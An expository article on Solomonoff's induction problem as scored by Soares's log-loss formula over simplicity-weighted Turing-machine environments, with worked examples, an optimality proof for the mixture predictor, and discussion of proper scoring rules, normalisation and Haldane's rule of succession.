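# Solomonoff's Induction Problem: Scoring Predictors by Log Loss over a Simplicity-Weighted Set of Environments

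## The problem as it is formally stated

Solomonoff's induction problem is a problem in the mathematical theory of prediction. A forecaster watches a sequence of bits and, before each new bit arrives, states the probability that it will be a 1. The problem is to find the forecasting method with the best total score over every sequence that a computer program could write, with sequences from shorter programs counting for more. It is named after Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), whom Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, calls the founding father of algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a program can describe an object. The formulation as a score is much more recent. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, expressed it in two equations before turning to the harder question of how a reasoner could learn about a world that it is part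 of.

### One bit per turn

The setting is a game played in turns. On each turn, a *predictor* (Soares calls it an "agent") sees all the earlier bits and gives a probability that the next bit is 1. An *environment* then writes that bit, either 0 or 1. The predictor's forecasts don't affect what the environment writes.

The simplest predictor always assigns probability 1/2 to the next bit being a 1. Laplace's rule of succession bases the probability on how common ones have been, assigning $(k+1)/(t+2)$ after $t$ bits, $k$ of them ones. It starts at 1/2, then moves to 2/3 if the first bit is a 1, and to 3/4 if the second is also a 1. Sterkenburg points out in a 2018 thesis on universal prediction that such a rule can learn frequencies but ignores order. On the string 010101…, its prediction stays around 1/2 forever, even though the bits plainly alternate.

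Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, held that almost all problems of induction, if not all, take the form of extrapolating one very long sequence that contains the relevant information. For example, sorting objects into two classes becomes sequence prediction if the sequence lists each object's description followed by its label, a single bit for the predictor to forecast. Sterkenburg is more cautious. He relays the statistician Philip Dawid's worry that real data often arrive all at once and in no natural order, and he adds that a passive forecaster cannot choose which data to gather, as scientists do. He still adopts the setting because he considers it general enough for conclusions about it to matter.

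The game has no best player until we specify what counts as an environment, how to score a forecast, and how much weight to give each environment. Soares specifies these one by one, and together they make up the whole formal problem.

### What counts as an environment

An environment is any Turing machine with an advance-only output tape, and Soares writes $T$ for the set of all of them. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer program: a finite list of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. "Advance-only" means that the machine can add bits to the end of its output but can't change the bits it has already written. The symbol $M_t$ stands for the bit that machine $M$ writes on turn $t$, and $\lceil M\rceil$ stands for the last turn on which $M$ writes anything, or infinity if $M$ never stops writing.

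Each machine takes no input and uses no randomness, so it produces one fixed string, finite or infinite. Two different machines that write the same string still count as separate environments. A machine may write three bits and halt, or write three bits and then run forever without writing more. These two cases are scored the same way, although no general method can determine whether a machine that is still running will write again. A machine that never writes has $\lceil M\rceil = 0$, and every predictor scores 0 in it.

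Soares limits the environments to strings that a machine can write. The aim is a predictor that can learn an arbitrarily complex environment, and Soares takes "anything computable" as the set that fits this aim. This set is smaller than the set of all endless strings, since all Turing machines fit in a single numbered list and no such list could hold every endless string. It is still very large. Sterkenburg observes that the computable hypotheses include every one that anybody could specify in enough detail to calculate its values. But he finds little justification for assuming that nature is computable, since computability is a limit on what people and machines can calculate and might not apply to the world. He thinks the restriction suits prediction methods far better than environments. Soares's formal problem instead restricts only the environments, and a predictor $A$ can be any function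 from the bits seen so far to a rational number between 0 and 1, whether or not a program could calculate that function.

### The score in one environment

Let $A_t$ be the probability that predictor $A$ names on turn $t$. The score of $A$ in environment $M$, equation (1) in Soares, is

$$S_M(A) := \sum_{t=1}^{\lceil M\rceil} \Big( M_t \log(A_t) + (1-M_t)\log(1-A_t) \Big) \tag{1}$$

Since $M_t$ is either 1 or 0, one of the formula's two terms vanishes on every turn (with the usual convention that 0 times log 0 is 0). If the bit is 1, $\log(A_t)$ remains, and if it is 0, $\log(1-A_t)$ remains. In both cases, this is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came. Soares does not state a base for the logarithm. Base 2 expresses the score in bits, and any other base would multiply all scores by the same positive number, so the choice does not affect comparisons.

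The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best possible score is 0. A predictor that was certain of the right bit gets 0 for the turn, one that gave it a probability of 1/2 gets −1, and one that gave it 1/8 gets −3. A predictor that gave the right bit a probability of 0 gets minus infinity, and its total stays there however well it predicts later. Soares calls equation (1) "standard logarithmic loss", but higher is better in equation (1), whereas the usual *log loss*, which Sterkenburg also uses, has a minus sign in front, so lower is better.

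Take an environment that writes 1, 0, 1 and then stops, and let the predictor be Laplace's rule.

| Turn | Bits seen | Probability named for a 1 | Bit written | Probability given to that bit | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1.585 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |

Laplace's rule scores −3.585 in this environment. The predictor that always says 1/2 scores −3, which is better by more than half a bit, because Laplace's rule considered a 1 more likely after the first bit and the second bit was a 0. In an environment that writes 1, 1, 1, Laplace's rule does better, scoring −2 while the constant predictor scores −3.

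Adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product. In the example, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and the base-2 logarithm of 1/12 is −3.585. Now 1/12 is also the probability that Laplace's rule gives to the whole string 101, because the probability of a string is the probability of its first bit, times that of its second bit given the first, and so on. Writing $A(x)$ for the probability that predictor $A$ gives in this way to the string $x$, the score over the first $n$ turns is

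$$\log_2 A(M_1 M_2 \ldots M_n).$$

So a predictor that forecasts turn by turn is equivalent to one that assigns probabilities to whole strings in advance.

On every turn a predictor divides the probability of the string so far between its two continuations, so its probabilities over all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits must sum to exactly 1. For three bits, Laplace's rule gives 1/4 to 000, 1/4 to 111 and 1/12 to each of the other six strings, while the constant predictor gives 1/8 to each of the eight. A predictor that scores better than another on some three-bit strings must therefore score worse on others, so ranking predictors requires deciding which strings matter more.

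Log loss also has an advantage over some simpler scores. Sterkenburg notes that it is what statisticians call proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. Suppose the next bit will be 1 with probability 3/4. The expected score is then −0.811 for a forecast of 3/4, −0.944 for 0.9, −1 for 1/2, and minus infinity for 1. If the score were simply the probability given to the actual bit, a forecast of 3/4 would score 0.625 on average and a forecast of 1 would score 0.75, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. Although the environments in Soares's problem involve no randomness, a predictor faced with many environments that agree on the bits so far and disagree about the next one is in much the same position as a forecaster with a biased coin.

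### How much each environment counts

Soares rejects scoring predictors on a single environment because predictors with that environment hard-coded into them would score highest. For example, if the environment is the machine that writes 101, a predictor that names 1, 0 and 1 on the three turns, whatever it has seen, gets a perfect score of 0 without learning anything.

When many environments are possible, their weights determine what a good predictor should expect. Sterkenburg uses the nine bits 010011000 to illustrate how little the data determine alone. They fit a pattern of one 0 and one 1, then two of each, then three of each, which makes the next bit a 1. They also fit a pattern whose blocks double in length, from one to two to four, which makes the next bit a 0. Soares appeals here to Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, and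 supports it by counting. There are $2^N$ possible explanations of length $N$ bits, so any particular long one should get less probability than a short one.

The counting argument justifies only part of the choice of weights. There are infinitely many machines, so giving each the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. For the sum to be finite, only finitely many machines can weigh more than any given positive amount, so all machines beyond some description length must weigh less than that amount. One could still give a particular 50-bit machine more weight than a particular 10-bit machine and keep the sum finite. Halving the weight with every added bit is therefore a choice, which Soares defends as "the most natural way" to favour simplicity.

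Measuring the length of a description requires a language for descriptions, which a universal machine provides. A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can run any other Turing machine, given its description. Soares fixes one universal machine $U$, writes $\langle M\rangle$ for the number of bits needed to specify a machine $M$ to $U$, and gives $M$ the weight $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$. A machine with a ten-bit description has weight 1/1024, and one with an eleven-bit description has half that weight. A different choice of $U$ would change the lengths and therefore the scores.

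Soares adds in a footnote that $U$ must be chosen so that the weights sum to 1. If every string of $N$ bits described a different machine, for example, the machines of each length would contribute $2^N \times 2^{-N} = 1$, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. One remedy is a code in which no description is the beginning of another. Four machines could have the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

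Such a code keeps the sum at or below 1. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write the results as bits, the chance that they begin with a given description of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. Since no description is the beginning of another, the tosses can match at most one of them, so these chances add up to at most 1. The sum can equal 1 even with infinitely many machines. If we number the machines from 1 and describe machine $k$ by $k-1$ ones followed by a zero, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This code wastes many bits, but it shows that the footnote's condition can be met.

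The total score, equation (2) in Soares, puts the pieces together:

$$SI(A) := \sum_{M\in T} 2^{-\langle M\rangle} \cdot S_M(A) \tag{2}$$

A predictor $A$'s total score, $SI(A)$, is the sum of its scores on all the machines, each multiplied by the machine's weight. Laplace's rule scores −3.585 on the machine that writes 101, so if that machine has a ten-bit description, it contributes −3.585/1024, or about −0.0035, to the total. Solomonoff's induction problem is to find the predictor $A$ that makes $SI(A)$ as high as possible. Because the weights sum to 1, $SI(A)$ is also the expected score in an environment drawn at random, where each machine's weight is its probability of being drawn. If every weight were halved, so that they summed to 1/2, every total would halve and the ranking would stay the same. But if the weights had an infinite sum, no rescaling could turn them into probabilities.

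The counterpart for a string of a machine's length $\langle M\rangle$ is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the string on the chosen universal machine. A million ones in a row have a low $K$, because a short loop prints them. Most strings can't be shortened much. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but fewer than $2^{N-9}$ descriptions of at most $N-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. In equation (2), the heaviest single machine that writes a given string and then stops has weight $2^{-K}$. Vitányi describes Kolmogorov complexity as a side product of Solomonoff's work on induction. It is named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who, according to Sterkenburg, reached it independently in 1965 while looking for a definition of randomness.

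### Scores that do not converge

In a footnote to Equation (1), Soares concedes that the score may not converge in the infinite case but maintains that it is still useful for comparing agents. For example, a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 loses one bit per turn, so its score after $n$ turns is $-n$, which has no finite limit in an endless environment. Soares does not explain there how to compare two predictors when both totals are minus infinity.

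Later in the same paper, Soares gives a measure of intelligence due to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It has the form of equation (2), with an agent's rewards in place of the logarithms. Its sum includes only environments in which every agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so it always converges. Equation (2) does not restrict its environments in this way.

A *horizon* is one way around the trouble. It is a turn $n$ after which scoring stops:

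$$SI_n(A) := \sum_{M\in T} 2^{-\langle M\rangle} \sum_{t=1}^{\min(n,\,\lceil M\rceil)} \Big( M_t \log_2(A_t) + (1-M_t)\log_2(1-A_t) \Big)$$

Soares's statement of the problem has no horizon. With a horizon of $n$ bits, the total score is finite for every predictor that never assigns a probability of 0 or 1, because there are only finitely many strings of up to $n$ bits, the predictor's score on each is finite, and a weighted average of those scores cannot fall below the worst of them.

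### From a method to a standard

Sterkenburg traces Solomonoff's ideas to his contacts with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who sought a logic of induction, and to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where artificial intelligence began as a field. The abstract of Solomonoff's 1960 report, which he reprints in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, already contains the central idea, which is to estimate a sequence's prior probability from the shortest input that makes a universal machine output it. The 1964 paper offers four "models of induction", which are methods for assigning probabilities to the ways a sequence might continue. One of them assigns prior probabilities to strings according to the lengths of the inputs that produce them, then uses Bayes's rule to revise those probabilities in light of data. By his own account, Solomonoff had few rigorous results. He had strong heuristic arguments that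 the last three methods were equivalent, but was not certain about the first.

Sterkenburg quotes the ambition behind these methods, which was to be "optimum with respect to all other conceivable models". Whether a method is optimal depends on the measure used. In 1978 Solomonoff gave an exact guarantee. If some computable probability distribution generates the data, the total squared difference between its probabilities and those of his method has a finite expected value, for which he stated a bound. This is a strong result about his method, but it does not by itself rank two other predictors against each other.

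According to Soares, Solomonoff originally posed the problem in terms of its idealized solution, a procedure that discards every machine whose output contradicts the bits so far and forecasts using the weights of the rest. Equation (2) separates the problem from this solution, so anyone can use the same formula to score and compare other forecasting methods, such as the constant predictor or Laplace's rule. The claim that the idealized procedure scores best then needs a proof, and a critic can dispute the set of environments, the logarithm or the weights separately.

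The separation also served Soares's own purpose. His paper is the fifth of six reports that set out the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to MIRI's announcement, *New report*. Soares wanted "a scoring metric akin to SI(·)" for a reasoner inside the world it predicts, but could not supply one. It was unclear which machines contain a given algorithm, how to score a predictor that its environment can alter, and how to weight possible realities by simplicity.

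## Four environments worked out by hand, and the predictor that scores best

We can't sum scores over every Turing machine by hand, but four environments are enough to show which predictor gets the highest total and why. Suppose the only environments are the endless strings 1111…, 0000…, 1010… and 11001100…, and their machines have the descriptions 0, 10, 110 and 111. The weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With a horizon of four turns, the strings to predict are 1111, 0000, 1010 and 1100.

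Two of the three predictors are familiar: the *coin guesser*, which always forecasts 1/2, and Laplace's rule. Only the third, the *mixture predictor*, uses the weights. The mixture gives each string $x$ a probability $\xi(x)$, the total weight of the environments whose output begins with $x$. After a history $h$, the mixture predictor forecasts a 1 with probability $\xi(h1)/\xi(h)$, as defined in *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026). Of the total weight of the environments that agree with the bits so far, this is the share that belongs to those that write a 1 next. If the bits are 1111, its forecasts are as follows.

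| Turn | Bits seen | Weight that agrees so far | Part of it that writes a 1 next | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 11 | 5/8 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 4 | 111 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first 1 rules out 0000…, the second rules out 1010…, and the third rules out 1100…, after which the predictor gives probability 1 to each further 1. The probabilities it gave the four bits multiply to 1/2, the weight of 1111…, so its score in that environment is −1. Sterkenburg also describes this predictor as a weighted average of the environments' own forecasts. Each new bit multiplies an environment's weight by the probability that environment gave the bit, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. These four environments are deterministic, so the multiplier is always 1 or 0.

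| Environment | Weight | Coin guesser | Laplace's rule | Mixture predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111… | 1/2 | −4 | −2.32 | −1 |
| 0000… | 1/4 | −4 | −2.32 | −2 |
| 1010… | 1/8 | −4 | −4.91 | −3 |
| 1100… | 1/8 | −4 | −4.91 | −3 |
| **Total score** | | **−4** | **−2.97** | **−1.75** |

Laplace's rule does well on the two constant strings and worse than the coin guesser on the other two. It gives a string of $n$ bits with $k$ ones the probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever order the bits come in. So 1010 and 1100 each get 1/30, while the coin guesser gives them 1/16. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, place the rule in a family of predictors that add a constant to each symbol's count before computing its frequency. Laplace's rule adds 1. The Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor adds 1/2, so its predictions move away from 1/2 faster,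 and its total score in this example is −2.76. Every predictor in the family is a mixture predictor whose environments are biased coins. Laplace's rule treats all biases as equally likely, so it would be the right rule for a coin of unknown bias, but it loses here because these environments are not coins.

The mixture predictor beats both rivals in each of the four environments, but equation (2) doesn't require this, and for any particular environment some other predictor can do better. For example, a predictor that always gives 1 a probability of 0.9 scores −0.61 on 1111…, ahead of the mixture predictor's −1. But it scores −13.29 on 0000…, and its total is −5.36, below the coin guesser's.

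### Why no predictor can beat the mixture

The proof adds up the same numbers in a different order. Instead of going through the environments one by one, collect everything that depends on a single forecast. Let $a_h$ be the probability that predictor $A$ gives to a 1 after the history $h$. An environment that writes $h$ and then a 1 contributes its weight times $\log_2 a_h$, and one that writes $h$ and then a 0 contributes its weight times $\log_2(1-a_h)$. Hence

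$$SI_n(A) = \sum_{h}\Big(\xi(h1)\log_2 a_h + \xi(h0)\log_2(1-a_h)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all histories shorter than $n$ bits, including the empty one. No term is ever positive, so the reordering is harmless even with infinitely many machines.

Each forecast $a_h$ appears in exactly one term. The predictor can be any function of the history, and its forecasts don't affect what the environments write, so changing one forecast doesn't change any other term. We can therefore maximize the total by maximizing each term separately.

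Write $p$ for $\xi(h1)$ and $q$ for $\xi(h0)$. The slope of $p\log_2 a + q\log_2(1-a)$ is proportional to $p/a - q/(1-a)$, which is positive when $a$ is below $p/(p+q)$ and negative when it is above. The term therefore has a single peak, at

$$a_h = \frac{\xi(h1)}{\xi(h0)+\xi(h1)}.$$

If $q$ is zero, the term rises to its maximum of 0 at $a=1$, which is also the forecast the formula gives. If both are zero, no environment writes $h$ and continues, so the forecast makes no difference. None of the four environments stops, so $\xi(h0)+\xi(h1)$ equals $\xi(h)$. The formula is therefore the mixture predictor's forecast, and no predictor has a higher total.

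In the example, the next bit is uncertain after only three histories. The highest possible values of their terms are −0.811 for the empty history, −0.488 for the history 1 and −0.451 for the history 11, which sum to −1.75.

A predictor that had to give the same probability of a one on every turn would do best with 5/8, the weighted proportion of ones in the four strings, and its total would be only −3.82. Most of the mixture predictor's gain over the coin guesser therefore comes from using the history.

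### Entropy and the shortfall

A second way to write the total score separates what no predictor can avoid losing from what a particular predictor loses needlessly. It needs two standard quantities from information theory. The *entropy* of the mixture over strings of $n$ bits is

$$H_n(\xi) = -\sum_{x}\xi(x)\log_2\xi(x),$$

and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the mixture to a predictor $A$ is

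$$D_n(\xi\,\|\,A) = \sum_{x}\xi(x)\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{A(x)}.$$

A string with $\xi(x)=0$ adds nothing to either sum, while a string with $\xi(x)>0$ and $A(x)=0$ makes the divergence infinite. As long as every environment writes at least $n$ bits, the total score is the weighted average of $\log_2 A(x)$. Subtracting the divergence from minus the entropy cancels the terms in $\log_2\xi(x)$ and leaves that average:

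$$SI_n(A) = -H_n(\xi) - D_n(\xi\,\|\,A).$$

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the same identity for log loss with the signs reversed. They use it to study predictors that are close to the mixture after training but not equal to it.

The entropy depends only on the environments and their weights. In the example it is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Even the best predictor loses this much on average, because it has to identify which environment it is in. The entropy already reaches 1.75 bits at a horizon of three, since three bits are enough to tell the four strings apart.

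The divergence is never negative, by the proof above, and it is zero only when $A$ gives every string the same probability as the mixture does. It equals the *shortfall*, which is the best possible total at horizon $n$ minus the predictor's own. The shortfall is 2.25 bits for the coin guesser and 1.22 bits for Laplace's rule. Swapping the two arguments would make the divergence for Laplace's rule infinite, because Laplace's rule gives some probability to strings such as 0001, to which the mixture gives none.

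What Li and Teng call the chain rule splits the divergence into one contribution per turn, and each contribution can be split further by history. For Laplace's rule, about 0.95 of the 1.22 bits come from histories that fit only one environment, such as 0, 10 and 111. After these histories, the mixture predictor gives the correct next bit probability 1, while Laplace's rule gives it less. After 11, more than one environment still fits. Laplace's rule then gives another 1 probability 3/4 and the mixture gives it 4/5, a difference that adds less than a hundredth of a bit to the divergence.

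The shortfall can also be interpreted through betting. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), an introduction to scoring forecasts, explains that when a gambler bets optimally, the gambler's log score minus the bookmaker's is the logarithm of the factor by which the gambler's money grows. Suppose a bookmaker sets fair odds by Laplace's rule and a gambler bets optimally according to the mixture. Over the four turns, the gambler's money multiplies by 2.5 if the string is 1111, by 1.25 if it is 0000, and by 3.75 if it is either of the other two. The weighted average of the base-2 logarithms of these factors is 1.22.

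### Other scores with the same winner

The proof used the logarithm only to locate the peak of each term, and other scores peak in the same place. The log score is *strictly* proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this to mean that no other forecast does as well on average as the true probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea of a proper score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit and proposed the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It credits the logarithmic score to Good in 1952 and the first clear statement of the general concept to John McCarthy in 1956.

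By a theorem in their review, a score is strictly proper exactly when, for any situation and any outcome that may depend on it, only the forecaster who always states the outcome's conditional probability given the situation gets the best expected score. In Solomonoff's problem, the situation is the history and the outcome is the next bit, so the mixture predictor has the best expected result under every strictly proper score. For example, under squared error, the expected error after a history is proportional to $p(1-a)^2 + qa^2$. Its slope is zero when $qa = p(1-a)$, so the best $a$ is again $p/(p+q)$.

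Unlike squared error and log loss, absolute error (the distance between the forecast and the bit) isn't proper, though *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists it beside them. For one bit it is 1 minus the probability given to that bit, so it rewards exaggeration just as the score equal to that probability does, as described earlier. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the general recipe for any loss, which is to work out the conditional probabilities and then choose the response with the smallest expected loss. Under absolute error, that response is complete confidence in the more likely bit. The *front-runner* is the predictor that follows this policy. In the example it is sure of a 1 until a 0 appears, and sure of the right bit from then on.

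| Predictor | Log score (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin guesser | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Laplace's rule | −2.97 | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| Mixture predictor | −1.75 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Front-runner | −∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two proper scores rank the same predictor first but order the others differently. The front-runner comes second by squared error, ahead of Laplace's rule, but last by log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they consider this unavoidable. The choice of the logarithm therefore matters for Soares's purpose of comparing predictors, though it wouldn't if the only aim were to identify the best one.

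### What is special about the logarithm

One reason to use the logarithm is that the scores from each turn add up to the logarithm of the whole string's probability, so the total does not depend on how a predictor spreads that probability over the turns. A predictor that gave two successive bits the probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 scores −2, and so does one that gave them 1/4 and 1. Squared error gives the two predictors different totals, 0.5 and 0.5625.

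*Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) illustrates the same point with a forecast made in two stages. Three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one occurs. A predictor can forecast the outcome directly, or it can first forecast whether the outcome will be one of the last two (probability 0.5) and then which of those two it will be (probability 0.6 for the second outcome). Both methods get the same log score, since log 0.3 = log 0.5 + log 0.6. But the squared errors, summed over the possible outcomes at each stage, total 0.78 for the direct forecast and 0.82 for the two-stage forecast.

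A second difference appears when there are more than two possible outcomes. MacKay imagines a match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One forecaster had given a Brazil win, a draw and a loss probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another had given them 55%, 45% and 0. The second gave the actual result a higher probability, but the first does better on squared error, which also depends on how the remaining probability was divided between the other results. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, and MacKay says that no other proper score has this property when there are more than two outcomes. For a single bit, the property rules out no scores, because the probability of a 1 fixes that of a 0, and infinitely many scores are proper. A string of four bits has 16 possible values, so the property does limit the choice of score for whole strings.

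Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a predictor that assigns probability 0 to what happens. The front-runner makes this mistake exactly once in each of three environments, and a single one, even in an environment of weight 1/8, makes its total score minus infinity. The mixture predictor can fail the same way outside the four environments it was built for. After 111 it is certain of another 1, so adding a fifth environment that begins with 1110, however small its weight, would make its total minus infinity unless the mixture included the new environment too. MacKay mentions "Cromwell's rule", the statisticians' advice never to forecast 0 or 1, and also defends the penalty, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome really does lose everything. If the set includes all Turing machines, the mixture follows Cromwell's rule, because for every finite string there is a machine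 that writes it.

Even when forecasts are not certain, log loss penalizes errors about rare events heavily. By MacKay's formulas, a small error in a forecast adds the same amount to expected squared error whatever the true probability $p$ is, but it adds an amount proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$ to expected log loss. The same error therefore adds nearly 13 times as much to expected log loss when $p$ is 1/50 as when it is 1/2.

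*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, describes an optional log score that caps the penalty by treating any probability below 1/1000 as 1/1000. It gives a counterexample to show that the capped score is no longer proper. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1/2000. If it happens, an honest forecaster and one who called it impossible receive the same capped penalty. If it doesn't, the honest forecaster receives a small penalty and the other receives none. Calling the event impossible thus gives the better expected score. The advantage is only about 0.0007 bits, but a best predictor under the capped score would round the probabilities of unlikely events down to zero.

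### Environments that stop

All four environments write for ever, and Soares's set also includes machines that don't. They complicate the claim that the mixture predictor is best. Take a horizon of two turns and three environments: 11… with weight 1/2, 10… with weight 1/4, and a machine of weight 1/4 that writes a single 1 and then stops. All three begin with a 1, so the first bit costs nothing. After it, equation (1) scores a second forecast only in the two environments that write a second bit, and the relevant term is

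$$\tfrac12\log_2 a + \tfrac14\log_2(1-a).$$

It peaks at $a = 2/3$. Read literally, the idealized procedure that Soares describes as the solution falls slightly short of the maximum score it is meant to reach, because it forecasts a 1 with probability "equal to the measure on remaining Turing machines" that write a 1 next. After one bit, the machine that stops has produced all the output required so far and still counts as a remaining machine, so the forecast is 1/2. The second turn then contributes −0.75 to the total, compared with −0.689 for a forecast of 2/3.

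The trouble is that some probability has leaked away. The string 1 has probability 1 under the mixture, but its continuations 11 and 10 have only 1/2 and 1/4 between them. An assignment that can lose probability in this way is a *semimeasure*. Solomonoff himself supplied the repair, which *normalises* the mixture by dividing each continuation by the sum of the two:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(1\mid h) = \frac{\xi(h1)}{\xi(h0)+\xi(h1)}.$$

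This is the same peak as in the proof above, where only the last step assumes that environments go on for ever. So the normalised mixture predictor is the exact maximiser of equation (2) for any finite horizon.

Outside this scoring problem, the choice is less clear. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) calls this normalisation the most attractive one, philosophically and technically, but concedes that it is not unique. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say the lost probability can be read either as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in hypotheses that have stopped supplying predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the unnormalised version can serve as an ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite strings together, which suits the first reading. Sterkenburg is unconvinced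 by that reading, since a setting meant to encode anything in bits should also be able to encode the end of the sequence.

Normalised probabilities score best in Soares's problem because Equation (1) neither requires nor scores a prediction of the string's end. If the end counted as a third outcome on each turn, with its own probability and logarithm, the same argument as before would favour the unnormalised values of 1/2 for a 1, 1/4 for a 0 and 1/4 for an end.

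A machine that stops counts towards the score until its last bit, so the best predictor has to allow for it until then. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) compares the normalised mixture with a "measure mixture", which leaves out every program that doesn't write for ever. In the example above, both forecast 2/3. If the stopping machine wrote a 0 before it stopped, instead of a 1, the normalised mixture would open with 3/4. The measure mixture would be certain of a 1, so its total score would be minus infinity.

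Normalising never lowers the probability of a string. Each step divides by the sum of the probabilities of the two continuations, which is at most the probability of the string so far, so every normalised forecast is at least as large as the unnormalised one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) concludes from this that the normalised version predicts just as well and keeps the guarantees proved for the original.

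The entropy formula also needs a small change. Over two turns, the three environments can produce 11, 10 or a lone 1, and the entropy of these outputs is 1.5 bits. The best total is −0.689 rather than −1.5, because the other 0.811 bits are uncertainty about whether the environment stops. The shortfall is then a sum over histories. Each history contributes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the best forecast of the next bit to the predictor's forecast, multiplied by the weight of the environments that write another bit. If no environment stops before the horizon, this sum equals $D_n(\xi\,\|\,A)$.

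Soares requires a predictor's forecasts to be rational numbers, but with infinitely many machines the best forecast may be irrational. For example, if the machines are numbered from 1, machine $k$ has weight $2^{-k}$, and machines 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on write a 1 first while the others write a 0, then the best forecast for a first bit of 1 is 0.1001000010000001… in binary, with ones at the square-numbered places. The gaps between the ones keep growing, so the digits never start repeating and the number, about 0.56447, is irrational. A forecast of 0.564 scores within a millionth of a bit of the best score, and more digits bring the score as close to the best as one likes, but no rational forecast reaches it.

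## An endless string of ones: when the score in a single environment is finite

Soares's equation (1) has no horizon, so in an endless environment it sums infinitely many logarithms. Whether the sum is finite depends on the predictor, even if the environment is just a machine that writes 1 forever.

The *doubt* on a turn is the probability that the predictor assigned to the bit that did not occur. In this environment it is the probability of a 0, and a doubt of $d$ gives a loss of $-\log_2(1-d)$ bits. The coin guesser's doubt is always 1/2, so its loss is one bit per turn.

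Laplace's rule has seen $t-1$ ones before turn $t$, so its forecast is $t/(t+1)$ and its doubt is $1/(t+1)$. In the product of its forecasts, every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it:

$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Laplace's rule has therefore lost $\log_2(n+1)$ bits after $n$ turns. Its forecasts converge to certainty, yet its score falls without limit.

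Now take a predictor whose doubt on turn $t$ is $1/(t+1)^2$, the square of Laplace's. Its forecasts begin 3/4, 8/9, 15/16. Each forecast splits into two factors, and both products telescope:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{(t+1)^2}\right)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{t+2}{t+1}=\frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{n+2}{2}.$$

The result tends to 1/2, so the predictor loses exactly one bit over the whole endless string.

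| Turns | Bits lost by the coin guesser | By Laplace's rule | With doubt 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.46 | 0.874 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.9986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 0.9999986 |

### Giving the law a chance

Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace this third predictor to a 1932 paper by J. B. S. Haldane. Haldane gave probability 1/2 to the law that every bit is a 1, and the other half to Laplace's assumption of a coin whose possible biases are all equally likely. After $n$ ones, the probability that the law is false has shrunk to $1/(n+2)$. If it is false, the next bit is a 0 with probability $1/(n+2)$, so the predictor gives a 0 a total probability of $1/(n+2)^2$.

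Haldane's rule is thus a mixture predictor. It gives $n$ ones the probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}$, which tends to 1/2 as $n$ grows, so the total loss tends to one bit. If the law had started with probability $w$ instead of 1/2, the loss would have tended to $\log_2(1/w)$, which is still only 10 bits for a weight of 1/1024.

Laplace's rule has no such term. It gives the endless string of ones probability zero, because the law that every bit is one is a single point in a continuum of biases, and a uniform distribution gives a single point no weight. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) concludes that, under such a prior, "even perfect evidence cannot justify a universal law".

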